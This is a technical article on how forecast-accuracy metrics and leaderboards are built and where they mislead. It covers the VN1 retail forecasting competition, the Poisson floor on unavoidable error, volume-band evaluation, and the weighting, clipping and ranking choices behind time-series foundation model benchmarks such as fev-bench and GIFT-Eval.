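The best entry under the Score forecasts the same quantile for every product, as it would under a pinball loss with fixed penalties for over- and under-forecasts. The Score is lowest when O and U are equal, so the best quantile is the one that makes the forecasts add up to expected total sales. For products with occasional sales peaks, this forecast is above the median, which minimizes MAE.

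Forecast errors also cancel in real data. In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022), Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues at the software company Blue Yonder tested several methods on M5, a later M-competition with daily sales of 30,490 products at Walmart stores. Their simplest method repeated the previous day's sales. Its total was within 0.01% of actual sales, but its forecasts were unbiased only for products expected to sell about one unit a day. After a day without a sale it forecast zero, which was too low on average, and after an unusually busy day it forecast too much. Another method forecast 1.39 units for every product on every day and came within 4% of the total.

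### The results and the January effect

Vandeput published the results in Foresight:

| Place | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combination of decision trees and two seasonal methods | 46.4% |
| 2 | Decision trees combined with a seasonal version of Theta | 46.6% |
| 5 | Decision trees combined with TimesFM | 48.1% |
| 12 | Naive forecast | 50.7% |
| 20 | Decision trees combined with two statistical methods | 52.7% |
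| Benchmark | Average of the last 12 weeks | 80.5% |

Most entrants easily beat the moving average that Vandeput supplied as a benchmark, but only eleven finished ahead of the naive forecast, which one contestant, Evandro Cardozo da Silva, submitted after trying several other models.

Vandeput attributes the gap between these two simple methods to the dates. The moving average covered the last 12 weeks of the year-end season, so its forecasts for January to March were too high. The naive forecast repeated the week of 1 January, when the peak was over. He thinks the naive forecast would probably not have done so well against the moving average if the scored weeks had come a little later.

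The Score made this mistake look especially bad because errors that go the same way for most products count in both of its terms. If every product sold 140 units a week before the new year and 100 afterwards, the moving average would forecast 140, with a WAPE of 40%, a bias of 40% and a Score of 80%. Its actual Score was 80.5%, which means that its over-forecasts came to about 40% of total sales. For the winners, the larger of total over-forecasts and total under-forecasts was 23% of sales.

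The winning entry's error was 42% lower than the moving average's (a ratio of 0.58) but only 8% lower than the naive forecast's (0.92). Vandeput usually advises against the naive forecast as a benchmark because it is too easy to beat. In VN1 it was much harder to beat than the moving average, but a single window can't show whether that would hold in another season. He acknowledges that a single scored phase is "always prone to luck" and considered adding another, though it would mean substantially more work for the participants.

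He credits da Silva's 12th place to skill, since it took judgment to see that such a simple method would work. It could also have been luck, if the method happened to suit that one January. Scoring the same methods from several starting dates would help separate skill from luck.

Vandeput's table gives only the sum of WAPE and bias, so it doesn't show whether the naive forecast lost to the top entries on accuracy, on bias or on both. The bias can't exceed the WAPE, so the winners' WAPE could be anything from 23.2% to 46.4%.

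Small differences in the Score have nevertheless become a selling point. Nixtla's *VN1 Forecasting Competition* reports that the company's pre-trained model TimeGPT would have come second, with 46.51%. A blog post, *Achieving 1st Place in the VN1 Forecasting Competition with Fine-Tuned Moirai Model*, gives 46.29% for Moirai, another pre-trained model, against 46.37% for the winners. Both scores were computed after the contest, when the actual sales were available. Beating the winners by 0.08 percentage points on 13 weeks of known sales is weak evidence that Moirai would also beat them in 13 new weeks.

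### Counting money instead of units

For the next round, VN2, Vandeput considered weighting the Score by value, so that both terms would count errors in euros. This can change the ranking. If a kettle costs €30, a lamp €60 and a mug €5, Y's shortage of kettles is worth €2,400 and its surplus of lamps and mugs €3,700, so they no longer cancel. Y's Score rises to 22.3%, and X wins with 18.3%. These weights come from a price list, whereas those in the earlier discussion of population estimates depended on a judgment about size.

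In the end, VN2 did not use a forecast-error score. *One Global Model, Many Behaviors* (Szabłowski, 2026) describes the winning entry and the rules. Entrants ordered stock for 599 store-product pairs once a week for six weeks, and each order took two weeks to arrive. Each unit of lost sales cost 1.0, and each unit left at the end of a week cost 0.2.

With these costs, too many lamps can't make up for too few kettles, because a surplus and a shortage both add to the total. The costs also favour higher stocks. In a simplified single-period version, the best stock level covers demand 1.0/(1.0 + 0.2), or 83%, of the time. VN2 fixed the problem of cancellation, but it still counted an expensive unit the same as a cheap one, which the value-weighted Score would have addressed.

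### The error that no forecaster can avoid

Slow sellers are also harder to forecast in relative terms, even if the forecaster knows each product's average sales exactly, because customers arrive at random. Using prices or percentages doesn't remove this difference between products.

Suppose daily sales again follow a Poisson distribution, which assumes that customers buy one unit at a time. Let P(k) be the probability of selling k units when the mean is μ:

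$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k\,P(k)=\mu\,P(k-1)$$

When μ is a whole number it is also the median, so it is the best forecast under MAE. Deviations above and below the mean balance, so the expected absolute error is twice the part that comes from sales below μ:

$$E|A-\mu|=2\sum_{k=0}^{\mu}(\mu-k)P(k)=2\mu\sum_{k=0}^{\mu}\big[P(k)-P(k-1)\big]=2\mu P(\mu)$$

Neighbouring terms in the last sum cancel and leave only P(μ). Dividing by μ gives the unavoidable error relative to the mean, which is 2P(μ), or twice the probability of selling exactly the average number. Stirling's approximation for k! then turns this into a simple rule:

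$$\frac{E|A-\mu|}{\mu}=2P(\mu)\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\mu}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

| Mean sales | Unavoidable error ÷ mean | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 113% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A product has to sell four times as much for its relative error to halve. When its mean sales are below about 0.69, a forecast of zero minimizes MAE, and the relative error is exactly 100%.

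This makes it hard to say whether the winning Score in VN1 was good. A perfect forecaster would score about 45% if every product sold three units a week on average, and 8% if every product sold 100 units. A score of 46.4% would be excellent in the first case and poor in the second.

sMAPE has the same problem. The best expected sMAPE is 94% for a product with mean sales of 1 and about 8% for one with mean sales of 100. MASE mostly avoids it when average sales are steady, because the past naive errors in its denominator contain the same kind of noise. A perfect forecaster would have a MASE of about 0.70 at a mean of 1 and 0.71 at a mean of 100.

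### Two departments with equally good forecasts

Tichy and colleagues show the effect on the M5 data. They worked backwards from the actual sales to construct a set of forecasts such that the sales looked like Poisson draws around them. No real method could have made these forecasts in advance, but they show what the metrics would report for a nearly perfect one:

| Department | Mean daily sales per product | MAE | WAPE |
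|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 36.8% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 49.6% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 76.6% |

The forecasts are equally good by construction, and only the departments' sales volumes differ. Yet a manager judging by WAPE would tell the forecasters to work on Hobbies 2, and one judging by MAE would tell them to work on Foods 3. The researchers call this mistake the naive scaling trap.

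The trap matters much less when two methods forecast the same products, because the unavoidable error is then the same for both, so the VN1 ranking is fairly safe from it. It matters when someone compares departments, companies or seasons, or sets a target such as "10% error" for all products. In *Forecasting Performance Objectives*, Tichy (2024) gives the example of a 55% WAPE, which is hardly a concern if a perfect forecast would have had 53%, but alarming if it would have had 2%.

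### Comparing forecasts within bands of volume

Tichy's remedy is to compare forecasts only with others of about the same size. The evaluator puts all forecasts of about 1 unit in one band, those of about 2 in the next, then 4, and so on. One product can fall into several bands, for example if the forecast is 10 apples for a London shop on Monday and 50 for a Manchester shop on Tuesday. The evaluator then calculates the metric for each band and compares it with the value a perfect Poisson forecast of that size would get.

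The bands must depend on the forecast, not on actual sales. A product with a correct forecast of 2 units a day will sometimes sell 5 and sometimes none. An evaluator who collected all the days with sales of 5 would find that most of the forecasts were too low, however good the method.

Tichy and colleagues also draw reference curves for grades from "excellent" to "unacceptable", convert each band's result into a score from 0 to 100%, and average the scores. They applied this to a decision-tree method on M5, using a version of WAPE that scores the whole predicted distribution. The method seemed to do better on food, with a WAPE of 57% in Foods 3 and 66% in Household 1. The average scores reversed that order, at 65% for Foods 3 and 76% for Household 1, because Household 1 contains more slow sellers.

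Their largest test used more than 250 million forecasts that Blue Yonder made for Sainsbury's, a British supermarket chain, in October 2023:

| Product group | Sales per product, relative to average | WAPE | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 200% | 37.3% | 88.7% |
| Ambient (kept at room temperature) | 75% | 58.4% | 80.2% |
| Non-food | 29% | 75.2% | 79.3% |

The WAPE for non-food products is twice that for fresh ones, but the ratings are much closer. Fresh products still have better ratings, so volume explains most of the gap but not all of it.

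Blue Yonder sells forecasting software and has applied for patents on the rating procedure. It set the grade boundaries from experience with its customers, and by those boundaries its own forecasts for all three product groups are "excellent", so the grades deserve some suspicion. The bands don't depend on the grades, and anyone with a list of forecasts and sales can plot the WAPE of each band against 0.80/√μ.

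Stefan de Kok, who heads another forecasting software company, calls the method the first good approach to the problem he has seen, but objects to describing the Poisson forecast as "perfect" because customers often buy several units at once. If every customer bought four, a product with mean sales of 100 would depend on only 25 customers, and its unavoidable error would be 16% instead of 8%. Even the best possible forecast would then have twice the error of the Poisson line.

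De Kok also points out that how hard a product is to forecast depends on more than its volume. A product that sells 100 units every day and one that sells 100 units on a few unpredictable days can end up in the same band. He would replace the grades with a range from the naive forecast to an "estimated best". This would bring back the baseline within each band, where the products are more alike than in a pooled score.

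Tim Januschowski, who has led forecasting teams at Amazon and Zalando, adopted the bands for his teams as soon as he heard Tichy present them. He would also group forecasts by time, to separate promotions and the busy last quarter from ordinary weeks, and plot total forecasts against total demand. Slow sellers also sell more before Christmas, he notes, but the rise is hard to see in any one product and obvious in the total. A pooled bias term can detect errors that products share, as it did with VN1's moving average, but it misses errors that cancel between products.

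## Benchmarks for time-series foundation models

Benchmarks for time-series foundation models average forecast errors across tasks as different as server traffic, hospital admissions and national carbon emissions, whereas Tichy's volume bands keep unlike products apart. These models are pre-trained neural networks, such as TimesFM-3 and Chronos, that forecast new series without further training. Researchers call this zero-shot forecasting. TimesFM-3 has about 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points.

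No model is best on every kind of data, but developers offer one model for all kinds and want one score for it. In tests by Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), Toto, a model from the software company Datadog, ranked third on series whose statistical behaviour drifts over time and sixth on stable ones. Its overall rank therefore depends on how many series of each type the benchmark contains and how the evaluator weights them.

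### From forecast errors to a leaderboard

Three widely used benchmarks, GIFT-Eval (Aksu et al., 2024), fev-bench (2025) and TIME (Qiao et al.), follow nearly the same procedure. TIME is built from 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never used.

| | GIFT-Eval | fev-bench | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Datasets | 55 | 96 | 50 |
| Forecast lengths per dataset | often several | one | up to three |
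| Error of a single-number forecast | MASE | MASE | MASE |
| Error of a predicted distribution | CRPS | scaled quantile loss | CRPS |
| Divisor | seasonal naive error on the same task | seasonal naive error on the same task | seasonal naive error on the same task |
| Average over tasks | geometric mean | geometric mean of clipped ratios | geometric mean |

The evaluator divides a model's MASE on each task by that of the seasonal naive forecast, then takes the geometric mean of these ratios over all tasks.

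If a model has a MASE of 0.9 on one task and 2.2 on another, and the seasonal naive baseline has 1.2 and 2.0, the ratios of model to baseline are 0.75 and 1.1. Their geometric mean is 0.908, so the model is about 9% better than the baseline. Averaging the MASE scores directly would give 1.55 for the model and 1.60 for the baseline, an improvement of only 3%, because the harder task would have more weight.

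MASE already divides by the seasonal naive method's errors on past data. Dividing again by the seasonal naive method's own MASE corrects for long forecasts, which raise every method's MASE, as they did for M4's yearly series. If a task has one series and one starting date, the past errors cancel, leaving the ratio of the model's MAE to the seasonal naive method's MAE, as in Davydenko and Fildes's measure. If a task has many series, the past errors still act as weights within it, so steady series count more.

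Benchmarks differ more in their metrics for distributions. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the error of a whole predicted distribution and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number. According to Shchur and colleagues, GIFT-Eval's version depends on the scale of the data, so series with large values dominate within a task, as they do in a pooled WAPE. Their scaled quantile loss applies the pinball loss to nine deciles and divides it by each series' seasonal naive error on past data, as MASE does.

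The seasonal naive baseline can be much easier to beat on one metric than on another. In *Mix, Don't Pick*, Nagpal, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial data and tested them on GIFT-Eval. One model scored 0.734 on CRPS and 1.049 on MASE, making it 27% better than the baseline on CRPS but 5% worse on MASE. This is probably because repeating last season's values gives a passable single-number forecast but represents uncertainty poorly. On fev-bench, the foundation models also beat the baseline by more on quantile loss than on MASE.

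### Which model leads

Shchur and colleagues summarise the results in two ways. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the ratios, so a skill of 30% means errors 30% below the baseline's. The win rate is the probability that a model has a lower error than a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task. These are the MASE results for some of the 21 methods:

| Method | Win rate | Place by win rate | Skill score | Place by skill score |
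|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 87.2% | 1 | 35.5% | 1 |
| TiRex | 77.0% | 2 | 30.0% | 3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 76.1% | 3 | 30.2% | 2 |
| FlowState | 70.5% | 4 | 27.8% | 6 |
| Toto | 66.6% | 5 | 28.2% | 5 |
| TabPFN-TS | 63.9% | 6 | 29.8% | 4 |
| Statistical ensemble | 47.7% | 12 | 16.4% | 15 |
| Seasonal naive | 20.0% | 19 | 0% | 19 |

Chronos-2 leads under both rules, but the order below it changes. TabPFN-TS wins less often than FlowState but by larger margins. It is one of only two foundation models in the test that can use information known in advance, such as planned promotions or weather forecasts. On the 42 tasks that include such information or related past data, using it raised the model's skill on the quantile loss from 34.1% to 42.5%, which probably explains why its wins are fewer but larger.

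Win rate and skill score disagree most for AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing. Its win rate on the quantile loss is 33.0%, well above the seasonal naive forecast's 19.6%, but its skill score is -26.8%. If it had matched the baseline on every other task, its errors on about five tasks would have to be a hundred times the baseline's to produce that score. Its skill score on MASE is +2.3%, so the very large errors must be mostly in its predicted ranges rather than its single-number forecasts.

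To see which gaps could be due to chance, Shchur and colleagues resampled the 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times and recomputed the scores each time. Chronos-2 stayed clearly ahead of every other model, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 were too close to separate. Shchur and Ansari, two of the benchmark's creators, also helped to develop Chronos-2 at Amazon. But TIME, a benchmark that other researchers built from different data, also has Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex as its top three models.

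Neither set of results includes TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. Its developers report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public benchmarks. *WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also tests it, on 37,665 tasks about simulated power grids, data centres, roads and water networks. In each task, models predict how a quantity will respond to a stated event. General language models lead, with a skill of 72.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the best time-series models, including TimesFM-3, reach 61% to 65%. These figures aren't comparable with the skill scores on fev-bench, because the WHATIF-BENCH baseline repeats the last value instead of the last season.

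The choice of data can reverse the ranking of two models. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared TimesFM-2.5 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that also received background texts. Gemini was far ahead on a benchmark with invented texts and slightly behind on one with real texts.

The ranking also depended on the dates of the forecasts. On 120 series of internet search volumes, Gemini had a lower MASE than TimesFM-2.5 before June 2024 (0.514 against 0.563) and a higher one afterwards (0.594 against 0.573). Gemini's training data ends in June 2024, so it could have covered the earlier months. The later months can't have been much harder to forecast, since TimesFM-2.5's error hardly changed.

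### Limits on a single ratio

The geometric mean keeps the same order of models whichever baseline supplies the denominators, but one tiny ratio can outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. Suppose a model is 5% worse than the baseline on 99 tasks and 1,000 times better on the last one. Its geometric mean is

$$\exp\left(\frac{99\ln 1.05+\ln 0.001}{100}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{4.830-6.908}{100}\right)=0.979$$

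The model seems to be 2.1% better than the baseline, although it is worse on 99% of the tasks. To prevent this, Shchur and colleagues clip every ratio to the range from 0.01 to 100 before averaging. The ratio of 0.001 becomes 0.01, and the result is

$$\exp\left(\frac{99\ln 1.05+\ln 0.01}{100}\right)=\exp\left(\frac{4.830-4.605}{100}\right)=1.002$$

With clipping, the model seems to be 0.2% worse. The clipped score is fairer here because a thousandfold improvement more often comes from unusual data, such as a nearly straight line on which the baseline fails, than from a much better model.

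Even with clipping, a perfect forecast on one task can offset being 4.7% worse on each of the other 99, which is more than the gap in skill between second and eighth place on fev-bench. A single task has more influence in the reduced version of the benchmark that Shchur and colleagues also offer. It has 20 tasks, so one clipped ratio can change the geometric mean by a factor of up to 1.26.

Clipping can also make the ranking by geometric mean depend on the baseline. Suppose model A has errors of 1 and 12 on two tasks, and model B has errors of 5 and 10. Against a baseline with errors of 1,000 and 10, both models' ratios on the first task fall below 0.01, so clipping raises both to 0.01 and B wins on the second task. Against a baseline with errors of 10 and 10, the ratios are 0.1 and 1.2 for A and 0.5 and 1.0 for B, and A wins easily. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that the order is independent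 of the baseline only if all ratios stay inside the limits. Only extreme ratios cause the problem, so clipping at 0.01 and 100 still seems a reasonable way to protect against freak results.

### What counts as one task

Each task has equal weight in all three benchmarks, however much data it contains. In fev-bench, the hourly electricity price in Belgium is a task with a single series, and the daily Walmart sales from M5 are a task with 30,490. If every series counted equally instead, the three M5 tasks (daily, weekly and monthly) would have more than 70% of the weight, and fev-bench would mainly measure how well models forecast one retailer's products. Many of those products sell slowly, and MASE can reward forecasts of zero for such products. fev-bench scores each M5 task from a single starting date, so even a task with tens of thousands of series can depend on one unusual month.

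The number of tasks per dataset also affects how much each dataset counts in the average. GIFT-Eval and TIME often score the same data at several forecast lengths and count each length as a task. Suppose the ratio of a model's error to the baseline's is 0.8 at all three lengths of dataset 1 and 1.3 on dataset 2, which has only one length. The geometric mean of the ratios is 0.90 over the four tasks, so the model beats the baseline, but it is 1.02 if each dataset counts equally, so the model does worse than the baseline.

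Shchur and colleagues use only one forecast length per dataset because tasks on the same data are correlated and add little insight. However, they treat the same measurements at different frequencies as separate datasets. Readings from electricity transformers appear four times, at intervals of 15 minutes, an hour, a day and a week. Nagpal and colleagues count 28 datasets in GIFT-Eval where Shchur and colleagues count 55, probably because the higher count includes each frequency separately. Confidence intervals from resampled tasks are likely to be too narrow in both cases, because the calculation treats four versions of the same measurements as independent evidence.

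Some subjects and frequencies also have many more tasks than others. Of the 96 datasets in fev-bench, 26 concern energy and 5 concern nature. Shchur and colleagues checked whether this matters by giving every subject, and then every frequency, the same total weight. They report that the ranking of the models stayed nearly identical. This is true of the foundation models, but when every frequency counted equally, the statistical ensemble, a combination of simple methods, overtook a neural network called TFT. The ensemble's win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, while TFT's fell from 51.4% to 45.5%. The reweighted results are worth checking for anyone who mainly forecasts monthly or yearly data.

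Qiao and colleagues computed the ratio of each model's error to that of the seasonal naive forecast for each variable, then averaged over variables instead of tasks. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 usually remained the top two, but the order of Moirai 2.0, TiRex and Toto behind them changed, and TimesFM-2.5 passed Chronos-2 on series with drifting behaviour. They call the right level of averaging an open question. M4's OWA involved the same choice between dividing averages and averaging ratios, which here arises within each task.

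They also warn that a forecast can be useless despite a low ratio. In one of their examples, TimesFM-2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 but missed the sharp spikes that were the series' most distinctive feature. On volatile data, foundation models tend to forecast a nearly flat line, which is often close to the median and therefore does well on MASE. Averaging over tasks differently can't correct this, because the problem lies in the metric.

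### Places that shift when a model joins

GIFT-Eval's rankings also use the average rank, which looks different from the win rate but always gives the same order. If M models take part and a model's average rank is $\bar{k}$, then

$$\text{win rate}=1-\frac{\bar{k}-1}{M-1}$$

Win rates range from 0% for a model that always comes last to 100% for one that always comes first. Chronos-2's win rate of 87.2% among 21 methods corresponds to an average rank of about 3.6. Shchur and colleagues prove that Elo ratings, which many leaderboards use, put models in the same order as win rates as long as every model runs on every task.

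All three measures depend on which other models take part. In this example, A, B and C are models and the numbers are their errors:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 (each) | Tasks 4 and 5 (each) | Win rate without C | Win rate with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 110 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 110 | 100 | 40% | 70% |
| C | 120 | 105 | | 20% |

B overtakes A on win rate when C joins the comparison, even though neither model's forecasts have changed, because B beats C on all five tasks and A beats C on only three. The geometric mean of A's errors is 1.9% lower than B's with or without C, so A still has the better skill score. A company could raise its main model's win rate by submitting several weak models that lose to it.

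Moirai 2.0's developers trained it on data from 28 of the 100 tasks in fev-bench. In the main table, Shchur and colleagues replace a model's results on such tasks with those of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Moirai 2.0 ranks just above Chronos-Bolt there, partly because more than a quarter of its results are Chronos-Bolt's. Shchur and colleagues also compared the models without Moirai 2.0 because of this overlap, and leaving it out had little effect. Toto's win rate on the quantile loss rose from 72.4% to 73.2%, its skill score stayed at 40.8%, and the other models kept their order.

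Publishing both the win rate and the skill score, as Shchur and colleagues do, is better than publishing only one. A large disagreement between them, as with AutoETS, is a reason to look at the individual tasks.

### TimesFM-3 on series that nobody had seen

Overlap with training data is hard to avoid when testing on public datasets. Meyer and colleagues examined 401 datasets that researchers used to test 22 foundation models, and found that only about 6% were absent from every model's training data. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore generated their own series to compare TimesFM-3 with classical methods. Besides the process with occasional sales, they simulated eight others, including seasonal data, a sudden change of level and growth that flattens out. They drew 200 series for each process at each of four lengths, from 24 to 200 observations, for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. Every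 method forecast the next 12 values.

The table counts the scenarios in which each method had the lowest mean MASE and compares its MASE with that of the best method in each scenario:

| Method | Scenarios won | Median ratio to the best | Worst ratio to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 16 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 10 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Seasonal naive | 4 | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Combination of three classical methods | 2 | 1.11 | 3.00 |
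| AutoETS | 2 | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Theta | 2 | 1.25 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 won more scenarios than any other single method, but the classical methods together won 20 of the 36. AutoARIMA, which chooses a statistical model automatically, was nearly as good in a typical scenario but sometimes failed badly. On one seasonal process, AutoARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 with at least four years of monthly data, and much less accurate with only two years. Ebrahim and colleagues conclude that TimesFM-3 was robust rather than the most accurate, and the last two columns support this.

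The worst ratios depend on which competitor has the lowest error. In a later version of the experiment, the seasonal naive method at first received the correct season length, as before. On the seasonal process with 24 observations, its MASE was 1.09, and AutoARIMA's was about twice as high at 2.30. The classical methods then had to detect the season themselves, which isn't possible with so little data. The seasonal naive method's MASE rose to 4.26, and TimesFM-3 became the best method with 1.45. AutoARIMA's ratio to the best fell to 1.58, although its own error had not changed.

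MAPE was not useful for the process with occasional sales because it is undefined for practically every series. It divides by the actual value, which has a 70% chance of being zero in each period, so the chance that a series has no zero in 12 periods is 0.3¹², or about one in two million.

Even with MASE, the ranking on that process depends on whether one averages the errors or counts wins. TimesFM-3 had a clearly lower mean MASE than the naive forecast at every length, but it was slightly less accurate on 64.5% to 72.0% of the series. The last value is zero about 70% of the time, and the naive method then makes the same all-zero forecast that narrowly beat TimesFM-3 on this process. When the last value is a sale of five units, the naive method forecasts five units for every period and does very badly.

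Ebrahim and colleagues also used the official test period of 1,000 monthly series from M4, which allows a comparison on sMAPE:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montero-Manso and colleagues (second in M4) | 7.82% | 0.889 | 0.831 |
| Smyl (winner of M4) | 7.98% | 0.907 | 0.848 |
| TiRex | 8.04% | 0.916 | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.11% | 0.917 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 8.05% | 0.929 | 0.862 |
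| TimesFM-2.5 | 8.15% | 0.922 | 0.864 |
| AutoARIMA | 8.50% | 0.939 | 0.891 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 8.40% | 0.971 | 0.900 |

Among the four newest foundation models, TimesFM-3 is second on sMAPE and last on MASE. AutoARIMA is behind Chronos-Bolt on sMAPE and ahead of it on MASE. Most of these gaps are too small to matter, and the researchers could not statistically separate TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and TiRex from the best M4 entries when ranking the methods on each series. On 101 US economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends, AutoARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, at 0.540 against 0.607 for TimesFM-3. The medians were much closer (0.411 and 0.426), because a few large errors raised TimesFM-3's mean. In those cases, it had extended recent movements, such as the 2024 interest rate cuts, far beyond what followed.

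### Language models and questions about time

Researchers who test language models face similar choices when the answers are numbers in different units. For *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) collected 3,434 questions whose answers are ages, durations or dates. About half concern Wikipedia tables, and the rest come from a synthetic test of reasoning about time. The usual metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the expected one.

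Exact match gives a near miss and a dangerous error the same score. In one of the study's examples, the correct answers to two questions are 8 hours and 3 hours. Model A answers 8 and 5, and model B answers 24 and 3. Each has one correct answer, so both score 50%, but A's wrong answer is off by 2 hours and B's by 16. Almost half of all wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions were near misses, off by exactly one, often because someone's age can't be determined from a birth year alone.

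Abbood and colleagues kept exact match and added sMAPE and a form of MASE, because an average error in raw units would have mixed seconds with years. Their sMAPE is the halved version, which runs from 0 to 100%. An answer that the evaluation program can't read counts as a 100% error. They don't apply sMAPE to calendar years and dates because these have no natural zero. For example, an answer of 2018 instead of 2009 would have an error of only 0.2%.

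These questions have no past series from which to take a naive error, so the study's MASE uses the spread of the correct answers. In the printed formula, $\bar{A}_u$ is the average correct answer in the same unit:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|F_i-A_i|}{|A_i-\bar{A}_u|}$$

MASE does cover dates, but it leaves out every answer that the program can't read, because it has no maximum to assign.

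The six models rank differently on exact match, sMAPE and MASE. Llama-3.3-70B has the best exact-match score, and Qwen2.5-14B is best on sMAPE. The two Llama models are best on MASE, with Llama-3.1-8B second despite being last on exact match. The rankings by exact match and sMAPE mostly agree, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.92 in absolute value on the two sets of questions, compared with about 0.4 for exact match and MASE.

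Abbood and colleagues suspect that synthetic training data distorted the other models' sense of plausible answers, since only the Llama models were trained without it. A simpler explanation for at least part of the change is how the study computes MASE. On the more popular Wikipedia topics, showing Llama-3.1-8B a few worked examples raised its exact match from 63% to 75% and halved its sMAPE from 33% to 17%, but doubled its MASE from 0.25 to 0.50. MASE was computed on only 1,225 of its answers to the 1,737 Wikipedia questions without the examples, and on 1,530 with them. The model probably scored better on MASE when it failed to give readable answers to hard questions. The Qwen models, which did worse on MASE, gave readable answers to nearly all the questions.

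The study describes the MASE divisor as the average deviation of the answers, but its formula uses the deviation of each single answer. That deviation is close to zero whenever the correct answer is close to the average, which can make the score very large. Answering 2018 instead of 2009 scored 5.12, which implies a divisor of less than two years and fits the formula better than the description. On the Wikipedia questions, answers that were too high had a mean MASE of 48 with a standard deviation of 335, so a handful of questions can decide a model's ranking.

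Dividing all errors in the same unit by one number, such as the average distance of the correct answers from their median, would stop answers near the average from producing enormous scores. An unreadable answer could be scored as if the model had given that median, much as Shchur and colleagues assign the seasonal naive score to a forecasting model that crashes.

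## The same forecasts split by horizon and difficulty

A company that reorders stock every month needs a good forecast for next month, and a model that is best at forecasting further ahead may not help. A leaderboard's average combines errors from short-range and long-range forecasts. *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, a post on Hyndman's website, warns that such a score can hide wide differences in performance on the kind of series a particular business has to forecast. An evaluator can look for these differences by averaging the same errors separately for each condition, such as each horizon (the number of periods a forecast reaches ahead).

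### Seven methods on 99,140 series

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2024), in *Forecasting with Deep Learning*, did this with sMAPE. They compared NHITS, a neural network that models a series at several time scales, with six classical methods. The 99,140 monthly, quarterly and yearly series came from M3, M4 and a collection of tourism data, with M4 supplying 96% of them. Each method forecast the last 18 months, 8 quarters or 6 years of every series. Besides horizon and frequency, they looked at three other conditions:

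- Anomalies are single values outside the seasonal naive method's 99% prediction interval, the range that should contain 99% of values.
- Hard series are the 5% on which the seasonal naive forecast had the highest sMAPE.
- Worst cases are the 5% of series on which a given method did worst, so each method has its own list. The average sMAPE over this list is called the expected shortfall, a term from finance.

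The table shows each method's rank, where 1 is best:

| Method | All series | Worst cases | Hard series | Anomalies | Anomalies, worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theta | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| ETS (exponential smoothing with trend and season) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ARIMA | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| SES (simple exponential smoothing) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Random walk with drift | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
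| Seasonal naive | 7 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

NHITS led on the overall average and at every frequency, but its lead was much smaller on the hard series. It was about level with Theta and ETS one period ahead and beat both at the longest horizon. It beat Theta on only about half of the series. On anomalies, only ETS beat NHITS on average. Theta beat it only in the worst cases, although the paper's summary names Theta as a method that beats NHITS on anomalies.

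### Twenty-four methods in ModelRadar

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, extended the comparison to 24 methods, including 12 neural networks. They dropped the yearly series, added some from the first M-competition, and shortened the forecasts to one year, which left 75,797 series. They also raised the share of hard series and worst cases from 5% to 10%. These are the leaders by condition in the preprint:

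| Condition | Lowest sMAPE | Next |
|---|---|---|
| All series | NHITS | ETS, then KAN (a neural network) |
| Monthly | NHITS | TFT |
| Quarterly | NHITS | ETS, then Theta |
| First period ahead | ETS and Theta | |
| Last period ahead | NHITS | |
| Stationary series (steady level) | Theta | |
| Non-stationary series | NHITS | |
| Seasonal series | NHITS | ETS |
| Non-seasonal series | NHITS | ETS |
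| Anomalies | ETS, TFT and Theta, all ahead of NHITS | |
| Hard series | SES | ETS, then Theta |
| Worst cases | NHITS | LightGBM (decision trees) |

The gaps are mostly small. Cerqueira and colleagues plot the scores as bar charts without giving the values, but they report that most methods have an sMAPE between 5% and 7%.

They also counted how often two methods drew, meaning that their sMAPEs on a series differed by less than 10%. Scores of 6.0% and 6.5% are therefore a draw, but the 2024 study set the limit at 5% and would have counted the 6.0% as a win. NHITS drew with the classical methods, especially ETS, on a substantial share of the series.

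NHITS and ETS had similar records of wins, draws and losses, so the gap between their averages came mainly from how badly they failed. With worst cases set at 10%, a method's average is

$$\text{average}=0.9\times\text{average on the other series}+0.1\times\text{expected shortfall}$$

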